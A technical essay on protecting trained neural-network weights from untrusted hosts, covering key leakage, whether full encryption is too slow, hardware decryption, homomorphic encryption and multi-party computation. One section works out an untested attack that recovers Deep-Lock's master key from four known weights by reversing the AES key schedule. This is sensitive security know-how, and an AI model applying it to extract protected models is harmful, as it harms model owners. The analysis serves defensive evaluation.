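A 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes, so a connection that would take centuries to leak a one-terabyte model could leak the key in about a third of a second. An employee could write the key on paper as 64 letters and digits. RAND notes that many experts consider it infeasible to read a whole model from a machine's electrical or radio signals, but that attackers can use such signals to get the decryption key. Researchers have extracted a key this way from outside the room, using equipment that cost $3,000.

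Organisations also lose secrets without any sophisticated attack. RAND cites findings that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the developer platform GitHub contain unprotected secrets such as passwords and access keys, and that tens of thousands of apps on Google Play have secrets written into their code. An owner therefore can't assume a key will stay secret once developers or customers handle it, although these figures mostly cover ordinary software credentials and don't measure how often a key in a protected chip would leak.

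The risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking a key. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If all of them have the same key, one leak unlocks the model for everyone with the file.

DVDs had a similar design. Anyone could buy a disc, but only licensed players had the keys to decrypt it. In 1999, hackers extracted a key from a software player whose maker had failed to protect it, and programs for copying DVDs soon spread. The industry could stop supporting that key on new discs, but not on the ones it had already sold.

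The owner of a publicly posted locked model would face the same problem. The owner could train a new version around a new key, but the old file would still work with the old key. The assumption is most reasonable when each chip creates its own key, never reveals it and keeps the decrypted weights on the chip.

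## The argument that encrypting the whole network costs too much

A locked model's file is readable, and the lock depends on a small secret. An owner might ask why anyone would do this instead of encrypting every weight. The usual answer is that full encryption is too slow. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The host controls the machine, so the weights need protection while the network is running.
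2. That means either decrypting the weights for every query or computing on encrypted numbers.
3. Both add a delay that grows with the number of weights.
4. The application needs answers in near real time.
5. The owner should therefore protect only part of the network.

### Who makes the argument

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, for an unusual kind of chip. Its memory cells both store the weights and do the multiplication. The cells keep their contents when the power is off, so a thief can read the weights from a switched-off device. Many programs use only a little of their data at a time and can decrypt just that part, but a neural network passes every input through all its layers. To run the image classifier VGG-16, the chip would have to decrypt all of its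 roughly 138 million weights before starting work and encrypt them again afterward.

Each of these steps also rewrites the memory cells, which typically wear out after a million to ten billion writes. At the low end of that range, a chip that decrypted and re-encrypted its weights for every query would wear out in about 14 hours at ten queries a second. Ordinary memory doesn't have this problem, so the case for encrypting only a few weights was stronger for this chip than for most hardware.

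Chakraborty and colleagues applied the argument more widely in their 2020 locking paper. Lederer and colleagues summarize them as arguing that encrypting the whole network would make predictions too slow for the many applications that need them in near real time. In *AdvParams* (2021), Xue, Wu and colleagues called the overhead of encrypting all the parameters "unacceptable" and changed as few as 23 of them instead. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that public-key encryption of a model's parameters would bring "huge overheads". According to the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024), *AdvParams* and a similar scheme decrypt much faster because they change so few weights.

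These papers mean different things by encryption. A public-key cipher lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but it is far too slow for gigabytes of data. Practical systems use it to send a short secret key, then encrypt the data with a faster cipher that uses that same key for encryption and decryption. The faster cipher is usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which most modern processors have built-in instructions for.

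Homomorphic encryption is much slower than AES. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed using it on trained weights, and Lederer and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind that encrypts only some layers because of the "huge runtime overhead". That overhead can't be used to estimate how long AES takes.

### When encryption at rest is enough

Against a thief who has the encrypted file but no key, encryption at rest is enough. *CryptoTensors* applies it to language models.

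A language model's file contains hundreds of tensors, which are tables of weights. *CryptoTensors* encrypts each tensor with its own random AES key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The tensors' names and sizes stay readable so that existing software can still parse the file, and a digital signature reveals any tampering with them. To run the model, the loading software checks the signature and the owner's conditions, gets the master key, and decrypts each tensor when it is first needed. For Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about eight billion weights, this adds only 99 kilobytes to the file.

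A host with permission to run the model can get the weights without breaking the cipher. After decrypting a tensor, *CryptoTensors* keeps the plain version in memory to avoid decrypting it again, and anyone who controls the machine can read it there. In one test, keeping the plain version in memory reduced the access time for a tensor of about 310 megabytes from 0.375 seconds on the first access to 0.091 seconds on the second.

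The host may also be able to bypass some of the owner's conditions. The loading software checks a local policy on the user's machine, and a host could alter the software to skip this check. The key server checks a second policy before it releases the master key. That check is harder to bypass, but it relies on measurements sent by the host's machine, which the host could fake unless the hardware signs them, as in remote attestation.

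The first premise therefore holds for a hospital that runs a licensed copy or for a phone's owner, but not for a thief who has only the encrypted file.

### Decrypting once or for every token

*CryptoTensors* reports how long each step of loading the 310-megabyte tensor took. Decryption took 0.055 seconds, about an eighth of the total, at a speed of about 5.6 gigabytes a second. Copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest.

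A language model with eight billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, can read its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading every weight once therefore takes

16 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 4.8 milliseconds

The processor has to do this for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes for a single user. Decrypting the weights at the measured speed takes

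16 GB ÷ 5.6 GB/s = 2.9 seconds

If the software decrypts the weights once, when it loads the model, the user waits about three extra seconds. If it decrypts them for every token, each token takes about 600 times as long as the memory read alone. A 100-token answer would take almost five minutes instead of half a second.

In the team's tests of the whole system with the Transformers library, encryption raised the loading time of Qwen3-8B from 4.6 to 25.6 seconds, but the model generated about 22 tokens a second either way. At its measured speed, decryption would account for only about three of the 21 extra seconds. For a server that loads the model once a day, the full 21 seconds is 0.02% of its time.

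Small networks take much less time to decrypt. The table shows decryption times for several networks at the same speed, assuming four bytes per weight for the image classifiers and two for the language model.

| Network | Weights | Size | Time to decrypt once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for handwritten digits | 86,166 | 0.34 MB | 0.06 ms |
| Classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,250,858 | 5 MB | 0.9 ms |
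| Classifier from *AdvParams* | About 11 million | 45 MB | 8 ms |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 552 MB | 99 ms |
| Language model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 2.9 s |

Xue and colleagues report changing as few as 23 weights, or 0.000205% of the total, which implies that the *AdvParams* network has about 11 million weights if both figures describe the same network. On a modern server, the overhead they called unacceptable could then be as little as eight milliseconds per picture, or eight milliseconds in total if the software decrypts the weights only once.

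Phones can be much slower. The Pixel 6 tested by Nayan and colleagues decrypted only about 50 megabytes a second, although fixed start-up time may explain much of the slowness. At this speed, decrypting the CIFAR-10 classifier would take a tenth of a second, and decrypting the *AdvParams* network would take almost a second. Decrypting for every query could therefore be too slow on a phone, even for a small network.

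A server can also generate the next token for many users at once, decrypting the weights only once for the whole group. With 64 users, this reduces the decryption work to about 45 milliseconds per token, but each user still waits 2.9 seconds for the next one.

### Decrypting on the way into the chip

Hardware can keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them as they enter the processor. This stops a thief from reading them off the wires between memory and processor. The hardware must decrypt the weights every time the processor reads them, so its decryption circuits have to decrypt data as fast as the memory supplies it.

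Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that encryption circuits were too slow to match a graphics processor's memory. A typical AES circuit handled about 8 gigabytes a second, while the memory delivered more than 160. The team simulated a graphics processor with six such circuits, which together could handle 48 gigabytes a second. During matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a neural network, the processor completed 45% to 54% fewer instructions per clock cycle than without encryption.

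Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, got a much better result with a prototype on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The prototype encrypted all the weights and intermediate results in off-chip memory. Across four image classifiers, encryption slowed it by at most 3.1%. Adding a fourth AES circuit to the original three would cut this to 1.9%.

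Part of the difference comes from how the two designs prevent the same data from always encrypting to the same result. The usual method combines the key with the data's memory address and a counter that increases each time the data changes. The processor may also have to fetch these counters from memory, which delays the data it needs. But weights don't change during inference, so *GuardNN* uses one fixed number for all of them.

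The FPGA prototype also needed less data per second. It classified at most 350 pictures a second, and three AES circuits could almost keep up with that. At 8 gigabytes a second per circuit, an H100 would need about 420 circuits to match its memory bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues say one circuit takes up more than a square millimetre and a whole processor takes up 90 to 600, so 420 such circuits could fill most of the chip. Nvidia's current confidential-computing designs avoid needing so many circuits by leaving the weights unencrypted in the graphics processor's own memory.

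The delay that encryption adds depends on the number of decryption circuits as well as the number of weights. With enough circuits, a designer can encrypt every weight in external memory and lose very little speed.

### How Deep-Lock decrypts every weight

*Deep-Lock* came out in the same year as the locking paper by Chakraborty and colleagues but took the opposite approach. Alam and colleagues encrypt every weight, decrypt all of them for every query, and call the method lightweight. It works as follows:

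1. The owner trains the network as usual and chooses a master key.
2. A key schedule, a fixed procedure for deriving many keys from one, produces a separate key for each weight.
3. The owner combines each weight's binary digits with its key using XOR, an operation that outputs 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match.
4. A substitution table, or S-box, replaces the result with another value. The owner distributes these values instead of the original weights.
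5. For each query, the user supplies the master key. The software derives the separate keys again, looks up each stored value in the reverse table, and applies XOR again to recover the weight.

The team used the S-box and key schedule from AES. The AES table works on one byte at a time, so a four-byte weight needs four lookups. For example, a computer commonly stores the weight 0.8 from the earlier neuron as the four bytes 3F 4C CC CD, in hexadecimal notation. Suppose the key for the first byte is 6C. Then

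3F XOR 6C = 53, and the table replaces 53 with ED

The file therefore contains ED. To unlock it, the software finds 53 in the reverse table and calculates 53 XOR 6C = 3F.

The team tested *Deep-Lock* on classifiers for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, which had 86,166, 180,438 and 1,250,858 weights respectively. The networks kept their original accuracy with the correct key, but on average did no better than random guessing across 100 randomly chosen wrong keys.

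The paper shows the timings only in a chart. It describes the extra time as "not significant" for the two smaller networks and higher for the CIFAR-10 network. The software decrypted the weights one at a time, and the team expected hardware that decrypts many at once to be much faster. These results support the premise that the delay grows with the number of weights, but all three networks are tiny by current standards.

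The team also tested whether an attacker with 10% of the training data could repair a locked network by retraining it. Accuracy stayed no better than random guessing. The same attack had largely repaired networks locked with Chakraborty and colleagues' method, including a CIFAR-10 network that reached 78.53% accuracy.

This result shows only that the locked weights are a very bad starting point for training. If the weights are ordinary 32-bit numbers, encryption turns them into nearly random bits, and about half of the resulting numbers are larger than 2 in magnitude, some extremely large. The test doesn't show that an attacker would fail if they discarded the locked weights and trained a new network on the same data.

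### Whether Deep-Lock keeps the unlocked model out of memory

Alam and colleagues write that *Deep-Lock* "never leaves the unlocked model in the memory". *Deep-Lock* restores every weight for each query, so the claim can hold only between queries, and only if the software erases the weights after each answer.

Erasing the decrypted weights after each query would help against an attacker who captures the memory at a random moment. If the weights stay decrypted for five milliseconds and one query arrives each second, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of capturing them. But a host can send its own query and pause the program as soon as the weights are decrypted.

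The software could instead unlock one layer at a time. Cai and colleagues propose this kind of schedule for their chip, so that part of the network is always encrypted. An attacker who interrupts the chip once would then get an incomplete network. A host that can interrupt the program repeatedly could still collect the layers one by one, and the CIFAR-10 network in the *Deep-Lock* tests has only six layers with weights.

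The master key is also at risk. Alam and colleagues suggest keeping it in a trusted platform module, a chip that stores secrets, and assume the attacker can't extract it. But the software needs the master key to derive more than a million keys. If it derives them on an ordinary processor, the master key is in memory during every query, where the host can copy it.

### Recovering the Deep-Lock key from a few known weights

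*Deep-Lock* may also be vulnerable to an attacker who already knows a few of the original weights. This is a deduction from the published steps, and Alam and colleagues did not test such an attack.

The AES substitution table is public. If an attacker sees the stored byte ED, the reverse table gives 53. If the attacker also knows that the original byte was 3F, then

53 XOR 3F = 6C

which is the key for that byte. Each known weight therefore reveals its own key. Full AES does not have this weakness, because it repeats the substitution at least ten times and mixes the bytes in between. *Deep-Lock* applies it once.

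The attacker can then work back to the master key. The version of AES with a 128-bit key divides the key into four words of four bytes each. It calculates every later word from two earlier ones:

W(i) = W(i−4) XOR f(W(i−1))

The function f leaves most words unchanged. For every fourth word, it rearranges the bytes, looks them up in the public table and adds a public constant. Anyone can therefore reverse the calculation:

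W(i−4) = W(i) XOR f(W(i−1))

An attacker who has any four consecutive words can compute the word before them, and can repeat the step to recover the master key. If each four-byte weight uses one word, the attacker needs to know only four consecutive weights exactly, which is 16 bytes of a five-megabyte model. With a 256-bit key, the attacker would need eight consecutive weights.

The attack depends on the key length and on how the key schedule covers so many weights, and *Deep-Lock* specifies neither. The standard 128-bit schedule stops after 44 words, while the CIFAR-10 network has 1,250,858 weights. If *Deep-Lock* continues the schedule by the same rule, an attacker who knows four weights can decrypt the whole network. If it reuses the 44 words, each known weight reveals the key to about 28,000 others. An owner could block the attack by deriving the separate keys with a function that is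 hard to reverse.

An attacker could learn four weights in several ways. Many developers start from a public network and leave some of its layers unchanged, so those weights are public. A pruned network contains many weights that are exactly zero, and the attacker could guess where four of them are adjacent. An insider could also write down the four weights, which take up only 16 bytes. To check a guess, the attacker only has to unlock the network and see whether it classifies a few pictures correctly.

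Full AES, as *CryptoTensors* uses it, would prevent the attack. Knowing some of the weights would not reveal the key or the other weights.

### How quickly the answer has to arrive

Zuo and colleagues cite self-driving cars as an application where a large slowdown is unacceptable, but they don't set a limit in milliseconds. The time available depends on the task, and simple assumptions give a rough estimate of it.

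A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second. If its computer decrypted a network as large as VGG-16 for every camera picture, the car would travel about three metres further before it could react, because decryption would add 99 milliseconds. For a network as small as the CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra distance would be about three centimetres. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. The eight-millisecond delay for the *AdvParams* network would fit within that time if all other processing took less than 25 milliseconds.

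A voice assistant speaking 150 words a minute needs a new word every 0.4 seconds, and a person reading a chatbot's answer at 240 words a minute needs one every 0.25 seconds. A language model that spent 2.9 seconds on decryption for every token would be far too slow for either. If it decrypted the weights once at startup, it could easily keep up at the 22 tokens a second measured in the *CryptoTensors* test.

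Overnight work has no such limit for each answer. If a hospital used a network the size of VGG-16 to recheck 50,000 archived scans, decrypting the network for every scan would add about 82 minutes in total, which the hospital may not mind if it doesn't need the results until morning. The language model could write 200-token summaries of 100 documents at once, with about ten minutes of decryption for the whole group. In eight hours, it could finish nearly 5,000 summaries if the rest of the computation took little time.

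Real-time applications have a deadline for producing each answer, not for loading the model. A car, for example, can decrypt its network before it starts driving. For many of these applications, full encryption is therefore too slow only if the software has to decrypt the weights again for every answer.

### Decrypting once where the host cannot look

The second premise covers only two options: decrypting the weights for every query and computing on encrypted numbers. It omits a third, which is to decrypt the weights a single time inside protected hardware and keep them there. Computing on encrypted numbers is indeed slow, and *CryptoTensors* cites several minutes per pass for a model with about 100 million weights.

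A TEE with remote attestation can decrypt the network at startup, which adds a few seconds. After that, the delay depends on how fast the protected hardware runs. The 2024 survey reports slowdowns of up to 50 times when whole models run in the protected part of an ordinary processor, compared with 3.1% or less on the accelerator that Hua and colleagues designed for neural networks.

Chakraborty and colleagues already assume that each customer has a trustworthy chip containing the secret key. If that chip also had enough protected memory, it could hold a small network's decrypted weights. Hua and colleagues simulated an accelerator with 24 megabytes of on-chip memory, enough for the five-megabyte CIFAR-10 classifier but not for a 16-gigabyte language model.

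Encrypting only part of the network saves time but doesn't solve the problem in the first premise. With *AdvParams*, an authorised user restores the 23 changed weights to recover the original network. If the recovered network is in ordinary memory, the host can copy it as easily as if the owner had encrypted every weight.

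## Computing on weights that stay encrypted

A host can't copy plain weights out of memory if its machine never decrypts them. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the machine computes on the ciphertexts. Most recent work on neural networks under FHE uses CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. CKKS works with approximate decimal numbers, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors.

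### How CKKS runs a layer

A toy version with the secret key 3 shows the principle. The user scales the input 2.0 up to 20 and picks a random number, here 4. Since 20 − 4 × 3 = 8, the ciphertext is the pair (8, 4). Anyone with the key can recover the input:

8 + 4 × 3 = 20

Suppose the machine has the weight 0.8, scaled up to 8, but doesn't have the key. It multiplies both halves of the ciphertext by 8 and gets (64, 32), which decrypts to 64 + 32 × 3 = 160. The input and the weight were each scaled up by 10, so dividing 160 by 100 gives the correct product, 1.6. CKKS then rescales the ciphertext, dividing it so that the numbers don't keep growing.

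Real ciphertexts contain two polynomials instead of two numbers. Each polynomial has thousands of very large coefficients, and random noise stops anyone from solving for the key. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients can hold 32,768 numbers, each in its own "slot". The machine can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate the slots so that every number moves the same distance.

With these operations and plain weights, the neuron from the earlier examples works like this:

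1. The user packs the inputs into two slots, (2.0, 0.5), and encrypts them.
2. The machine multiplies them by the weights (0.8, −0.6), which gives (1.6, −0.3).
3. It rotates a copy by one place to get (−0.3, 1.6).
4. It adds the two, which gives (1.3, 1.3), and then adds the bias to get (1.4, 1.4).

Of these values, the machine sees only the weights and the bias. It needs the rotation because it cannot pick out a single slot. A large layer can need thousands of rotations, so much of the research is about how to arrange the numbers. For example, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) stores several interleaved copies of a short list of inputs in one ciphertext, which needs fewer rotations than padding the list with zeros.

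The last step, ReLU, is harder because CKKS can't check whether an encrypted number is negative. The machine has to use a polynomial that resembles ReLU over a limited range. Between −2 and 2, a simple choice is

x/2 + x²/4 + 1/8

Within the range, this polynomial is off by at most 1/8. For the neuron's 1.4, it gives 1.315. Outside the range, it is much less accurate, giving 2.125 instead of 0 for −4. A polynomial of higher degree is more accurate but needs more multiplications.

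Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source FHE system that runs Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They measured the range at each layer on sample texts and widened it by 20%, but an unusual prompt could still produce values outside it. They also tested how much error the model tolerates. Accepting a larger error in one function, SiLU, roughly halved the total degree of its polynomials across the 32 layers.

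Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. To avoid computing large exponentials, Fan and colleagues first compute the shares for scaled-down scores, then repeatedly square each share and divide it by the sum of the squares. Each round gives the correct shares for scores twice as large. For example, squaring shares of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.0625 and 0.5625, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.1 and 0.9.

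Each multiplication and rescaling uses up one "level", and a ciphertext has a limited number of them. When they run out, the machine has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which in effect runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of bootstrapping that consumes 33 levels and leaves 18 for the network.

### Which steps take the most time

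Jayashankar and colleagues bootstrap 5,890 times to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. On an Nvidia B200, one bootstrap run alone takes 14.5 milliseconds, and the whole prompt takes 241 seconds. If each bootstrap takes as long inside the model as it does alone, bootstrapping accounts for 85 of those seconds.

Matrix multiplication can take even longer. Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, an earlier FHE system, to Llama-3-8B. One layer took 59.2 seconds on an H100, with 44.8 seconds spent on matrix multiplication, 5.3 on the nonlinear functions, and 9.1 on bootstrapping and the remaining work.

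In a separate measurement of the matrix multiplications, arranging unencrypted weights and converting them into polynomials took 28 of 44 seconds. Fan and colleagues rearranged the data to reuse the converted weights. This and their other changes reduced the time for the whole model from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

Rotations take a lot of computation and memory because a rotated ciphertext no longer matches the original secret key. The machine has to convert the ciphertext back, a step called key switching, using evaluation keys that don't reveal the secret key. For a large network, these evaluation keys typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes.

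### Most systems encrypt the prompt and leave the weights plain

In most published systems, the user encrypts the input and the server holds the weights unencrypted. *Fiona* (2026), a method for speeding up encrypted inference, calls them "plaintext weights". Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Yu and colleagues want to keep the weights from the user, but the server still holds them unencrypted.

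This arrangement lets a hospital use a developer's server without revealing its scans. It doesn't protect the weights when their owner has put them on the hospital's computer or a rented server. The best current timings are therefore for a different kind of protection from the one an owner needs against an untrusted host.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest results so far. Its software automatically divides the work among several graphics processors. All the encrypted timings below use encrypted inputs and unencrypted weights. The unencrypted timings come from Jayashankar and colleagues and are for a single processor of the same type.

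| Source | Task | Hardware | Encrypted input, plain weights | Nothing encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Classify a small photograph with ResNet-20 | One H100 | 0.62 s | 0.003 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | The same | Eight B200s | 0.30 s | 0.002 s |
| You and colleagues | Run BERT-Base, a small language model | One H100 | 15.0 s | 0.007 s |
| You and colleagues | The same | Eight H100s | 4.94 s | 0.007 s |
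| Fan and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s | 0.03 s |
| You and colleagues | The same | One H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s |
| You and colleagues | The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 0.03 s |

On one H100, the fastest encrypted run of Llama-3-8B is about 3,000 times slower than the unencrypted one. Eight processors make it only 3.7 times faster, partly because they have to exchange large ciphertexts.

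Processing the prompt also produces only the first token of the answer. Yu and colleagues report that each further token takes less than 100 seconds on a graphics processor, again with plain weights. At 100 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take more than two and a half hours. The H100 in the earlier calculation could read its weights often enough to generate the same answer in about half a second.

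The technology is improving quickly, though. With THOR, BERT-Base took 602 seconds on an A100 in 2025, and You and colleagues cut this to 24.6 seconds. So the figure of several minutes that *CryptoTensors* cited for a model of roughly this size is out of date for encrypted inputs.

ResNet-20 is the closest match to the small image classifiers in the 2020 argument. At 0.3 seconds per photograph, it might be fast enough for someone waiting at a door lock, but it would have to run nine times faster to keep up with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Reaching 0.3 seconds also required eight data-centre processors, which no phone or car has.

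Jayashankar and colleagues consider delays of tens of seconds unsuitable for most interactive services. They suggest uses where such delays are acceptable, like estimating a patient's genetic risk or helping a law firm find relevant files among a client's documents.

### What it costs to encrypt the weights too

Encrypting the weights but leaving the input plain saves time only in the first layer. Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, a post by a company that develops FHE software, points out that multiplying a plain input by encrypted weights gives an encrypted output. From the second layer on, the machine has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

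In the toy scheme, the weight 8 could become the ciphertext (5, 1), since 5 + 1 × 3 = 8. If s is the secret key, multiplying this by the encrypted input (8, 4) gives

(5 + s)(8 + 4s) = 40 + 28s + 4s²

With s = 3, this is again 160. But the ciphertext now has three parts instead of two, and further multiplications would add more. The machine shrinks it back to two through relinearisation, which requires key switching, as a rotation does.

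Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, measured the extra computing time an owner needs to hide the weights from a cloud provider or a device. With polynomials of 4,096 coefficients, multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.7 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. Relinearisation took 16.1 times as long as that baseline, and rescaling took 7.6 times as long.

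Excluding rescaling, multiplying by encrypted weights takes 18.8 times as long as multiplying by plain weights. Both operations need rescaling, however, and including it reduces the ratio to about three (26.4 against 8.6). In tests on network layers, encrypting all the weights made the multiplications 20 to 36 times slower without rescaling and three to four times slower with it.

The right ratio for a real network depends on how often it rescales, since a program can sometimes add up many products and rescale only the sum. The tests by Rizomiliotis and colleagues also left out additions and rotations, which take the same time whether the weights are encrypted or plain, so a whole layer would slow down less than its multiplications do.

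Large language models provide another way to estimate the computing time, because part of processing an encrypted prompt already involves multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts. The attention step compares tokens with one another, and both sides of the comparison come from the user's encrypted prompt. In the THOR-based version that Fan and colleagues timed, these multiplications took 6.8 seconds per layer for a 128-token prompt.

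The weight matrices in each layer of Llama-3-8B involve 208 times as many multiplications as those attention products. If the machine multiplied encrypted weights at the same speed, it would need

208 × 6.8 s × 32 layers ≈ 12.5 hours

The same version takes about 28 minutes with plain weights. A faster program would lower both numbers. Jayashankar and colleagues multiply two encrypted 128 × 128 matrices in 41 milliseconds on a B200. At that speed, multiplying by the weight matrices would take almost five hours, compared with four minutes for the whole prompt with plain weights. These estimates are rough because they ignore extra bootstrapping and because a program designed for encrypted weights could arrange the data better.

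Few hardware designs address this case. In *FAME*, Xu, Kannan and Prasanna (2025) describe a company that uploads an encrypted model to a cloud provider, which then runs it on other people's encrypted data. They write that earlier accelerators were designed for unencrypted models. Their design, for a reconfigurable chip, multiplies two encrypted 160 × 160 matrices in about three seconds in simulation. The fastest processor-based method they tested took over an hour.

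Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS*, found a much cheaper method for large matrices. They treat the ciphertexts of a matrix M as two ordinary matrices A and B that satisfy

S × A + B ≈ M

where S comes from the secret key. To multiply M by a plain matrix U, the machine only has to calculate A × U and B × U, which it can do with the same fast software that everyone uses for unencrypted matrices. If it can prepare U in advance, one multiplication is enough. When both matrices are encrypted, it needs four.

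By this count, encrypting the weights multiplies the work by two to four. At least for large matrices, that contradicts Zama's statement that multiplying two ciphertexts is "orders-of-magnitude slower" than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. In the team's tests, encrypted multiplication of large square matrices took only 4 to 12 times as long as ordinary multiplication.

The four-multiplication method needs matrices with thousands of rows and columns, but the matrix for a 128-token prompt has only 128 columns. A more flexible version handles other shapes with eight multiplications, some of which may be larger than the original one. The rest of the network also needs its data in a different format. Bae and colleagues tested matrix operations, not a complete language model, so they haven't shown that a complete model can run this efficiently with encrypted weights. But the estimates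 of five and 12.5 hours may well be much too high for software built around their method.

Memory is a further problem. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that converting a 16-bit weight into CKKS format makes it about 110 times larger, even before encryption. Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 1.8 terabytes. Encrypting the weights would double this, because a ciphertext has two polynomials and a converted but unencrypted weight has only one.

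In practice, systems also store many copies of the weights to avoid rotations. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that this brings Llama-3-8B to 112 terabytes. They compress it to just under one terabyte by storing repeated values only once. That would not work on encrypted weights, because encryption makes the repeated values look random.

### Who can decrypt the answer

Even if computing on encrypted weights were fast, the output would still be encrypted. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the usual case, where a user encrypts their data, gets back an encrypted result and decrypts it with their own key. When the weights are encrypted too, the user's key alone can't decrypt the result.

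Suppose the owner of the radiology network encrypts the weights with its own key and gives them to a hospital. The hospital encrypts a scan with the owner's public key, runs the network and gets an encrypted diagnosis. It needs the owner's secret key to read the diagnosis, but that key also decrypts the weights. In the toy scheme, anyone who knows the key is 3 can turn (5, 1) back into 8.

The hospital therefore has to send every encrypted diagnosis to the owner for decryption. This is little work for the owner, because the hospital runs the network, and it lets the owner count the scans and refuse service to a hospital that hasn't paid. But the hospital can't use the network offline, and the owner sees the diagnoses unless the hospital disguises them first, for example by adding a random number that it later subtracts.

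A scheme with separate keys for the owner and the hospital still needs a connection. Zama notes that the designers would have to ensure that only the user can decrypt the output. If the output depends on both keys, both parties have to help decrypt it. If the owner instead gives the machine a way to convert the output to the hospital's key, the hospital may be able to convert the weights the same way and read them.

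Decrypting answers for the host is also risky. The FHE systems described here assume that the host follows the protocol, and Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE by itself doesn't guarantee a correct computation. A dishonest hospital could send the owner an encrypted weight instead of an encrypted diagnosis, and an owner who decrypts everything it receives would reveal the weight.

The owner can limit this by returning only a label. One of ten labels contains at most 3.3 bits of information. The CIFAR-10 classifier from the *Deep-Lock* tests has 1,250,858 weights of 32 bits each, so a host would need about 12 million queries to extract all of them exactly. It would need far fewer to extract rounded weights or to train an imitation from the labels. With CKKS, returning exact decrypted numbers can also reveal the secret key, as Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021. They proposed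 adding noise to the numbers before returning them.

If the owner has to be online for every query, it may as well run the network itself. Zama recommends that the owner do this, keeping the unencrypted weights on a server it trusts while users send encrypted inputs. Zama's demonstration, which classifies the sentiment of short messages, takes about 12 seconds per message. Encrypted weights make more sense for an owner that wants to rent computing power from a cloud provider it doesn't trust, and that can receive and decrypt the answers itself.

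To let the hospital work offline, the owner would need a program that runs the network and reveals the answer but nothing else about the weights or the key. Cryptographers call this technique program obfuscation. It is much stronger than tools such as *ModelObfuscator*, which only make a model harder to read.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of equal size always give the same answers, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from widely accepted assumptions, but their construction is far too slow to run a neural network. A perfectly obfuscated network would still answer queries, so a host could use it without limit or distil it.

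### Splitting the weights between several parties

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide the weights without encrypting them under a single key. The owner splits each weight into random shares and gives them to different parties. For example, it could split 0.8 into 5.3 and −4.5 and send one share to each of two cloud companies. The user splits the input 2.0 into 0.7 and 1.3 in the same way. The product is

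(5.3 − 4.5) × (0.7 + 1.3) = 3.71 + 6.89 − 3.15 − 5.85 = 1.6

The first company can calculate 5.3 × 0.7 = 3.71 on its own, and the second can calculate −4.5 × 1.3 = −5.85. The other two terms combine a share from each company, so the companies have to exchange disguised messages to calculate them. They then send their shares of the result to the user, who adds them up. Real systems use whole numbers modulo a very large number, so that a single share reveals nothing.

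The owner can go offline after handing out the shares. But the two companies must not collude, because anyone with both shares can add 5.3 and −4.5 to get the weight. The owner can't check from the outside whether they are colluding, and a court order to both companies or a hacker who breaks into both would also expose the weight.

Other MPC systems split only the user's data. In *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), the user and the server each hold a share of the input, and the server has the weights. An owner who runs that server doesn't have to trust another company with the weights, but has to be online and do much of the computing.

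In both arrangements, the parties have to communicate throughout the computation. In each layer of Llama-3-8B, SiLU acts on 14,336 numbers per token. For a 128-token prompt, sending these numbers once in each of the 32 layers, at eight bytes per number, would mean transferring about 470 megabytes. Real protocols send several messages for each nonlinear function. If a protocol needed ten exchanges per layer and each took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the parties would spend 16 seconds waiting for messages.

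Jayashankar and colleagues report that BOLT, which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens, even when the parties are on the same local network. The best FHE systems are now much faster, although they ran on different hardware. PUMA, an MPC system from 2023, could run LLaMA-7B but took around five minutes per token.

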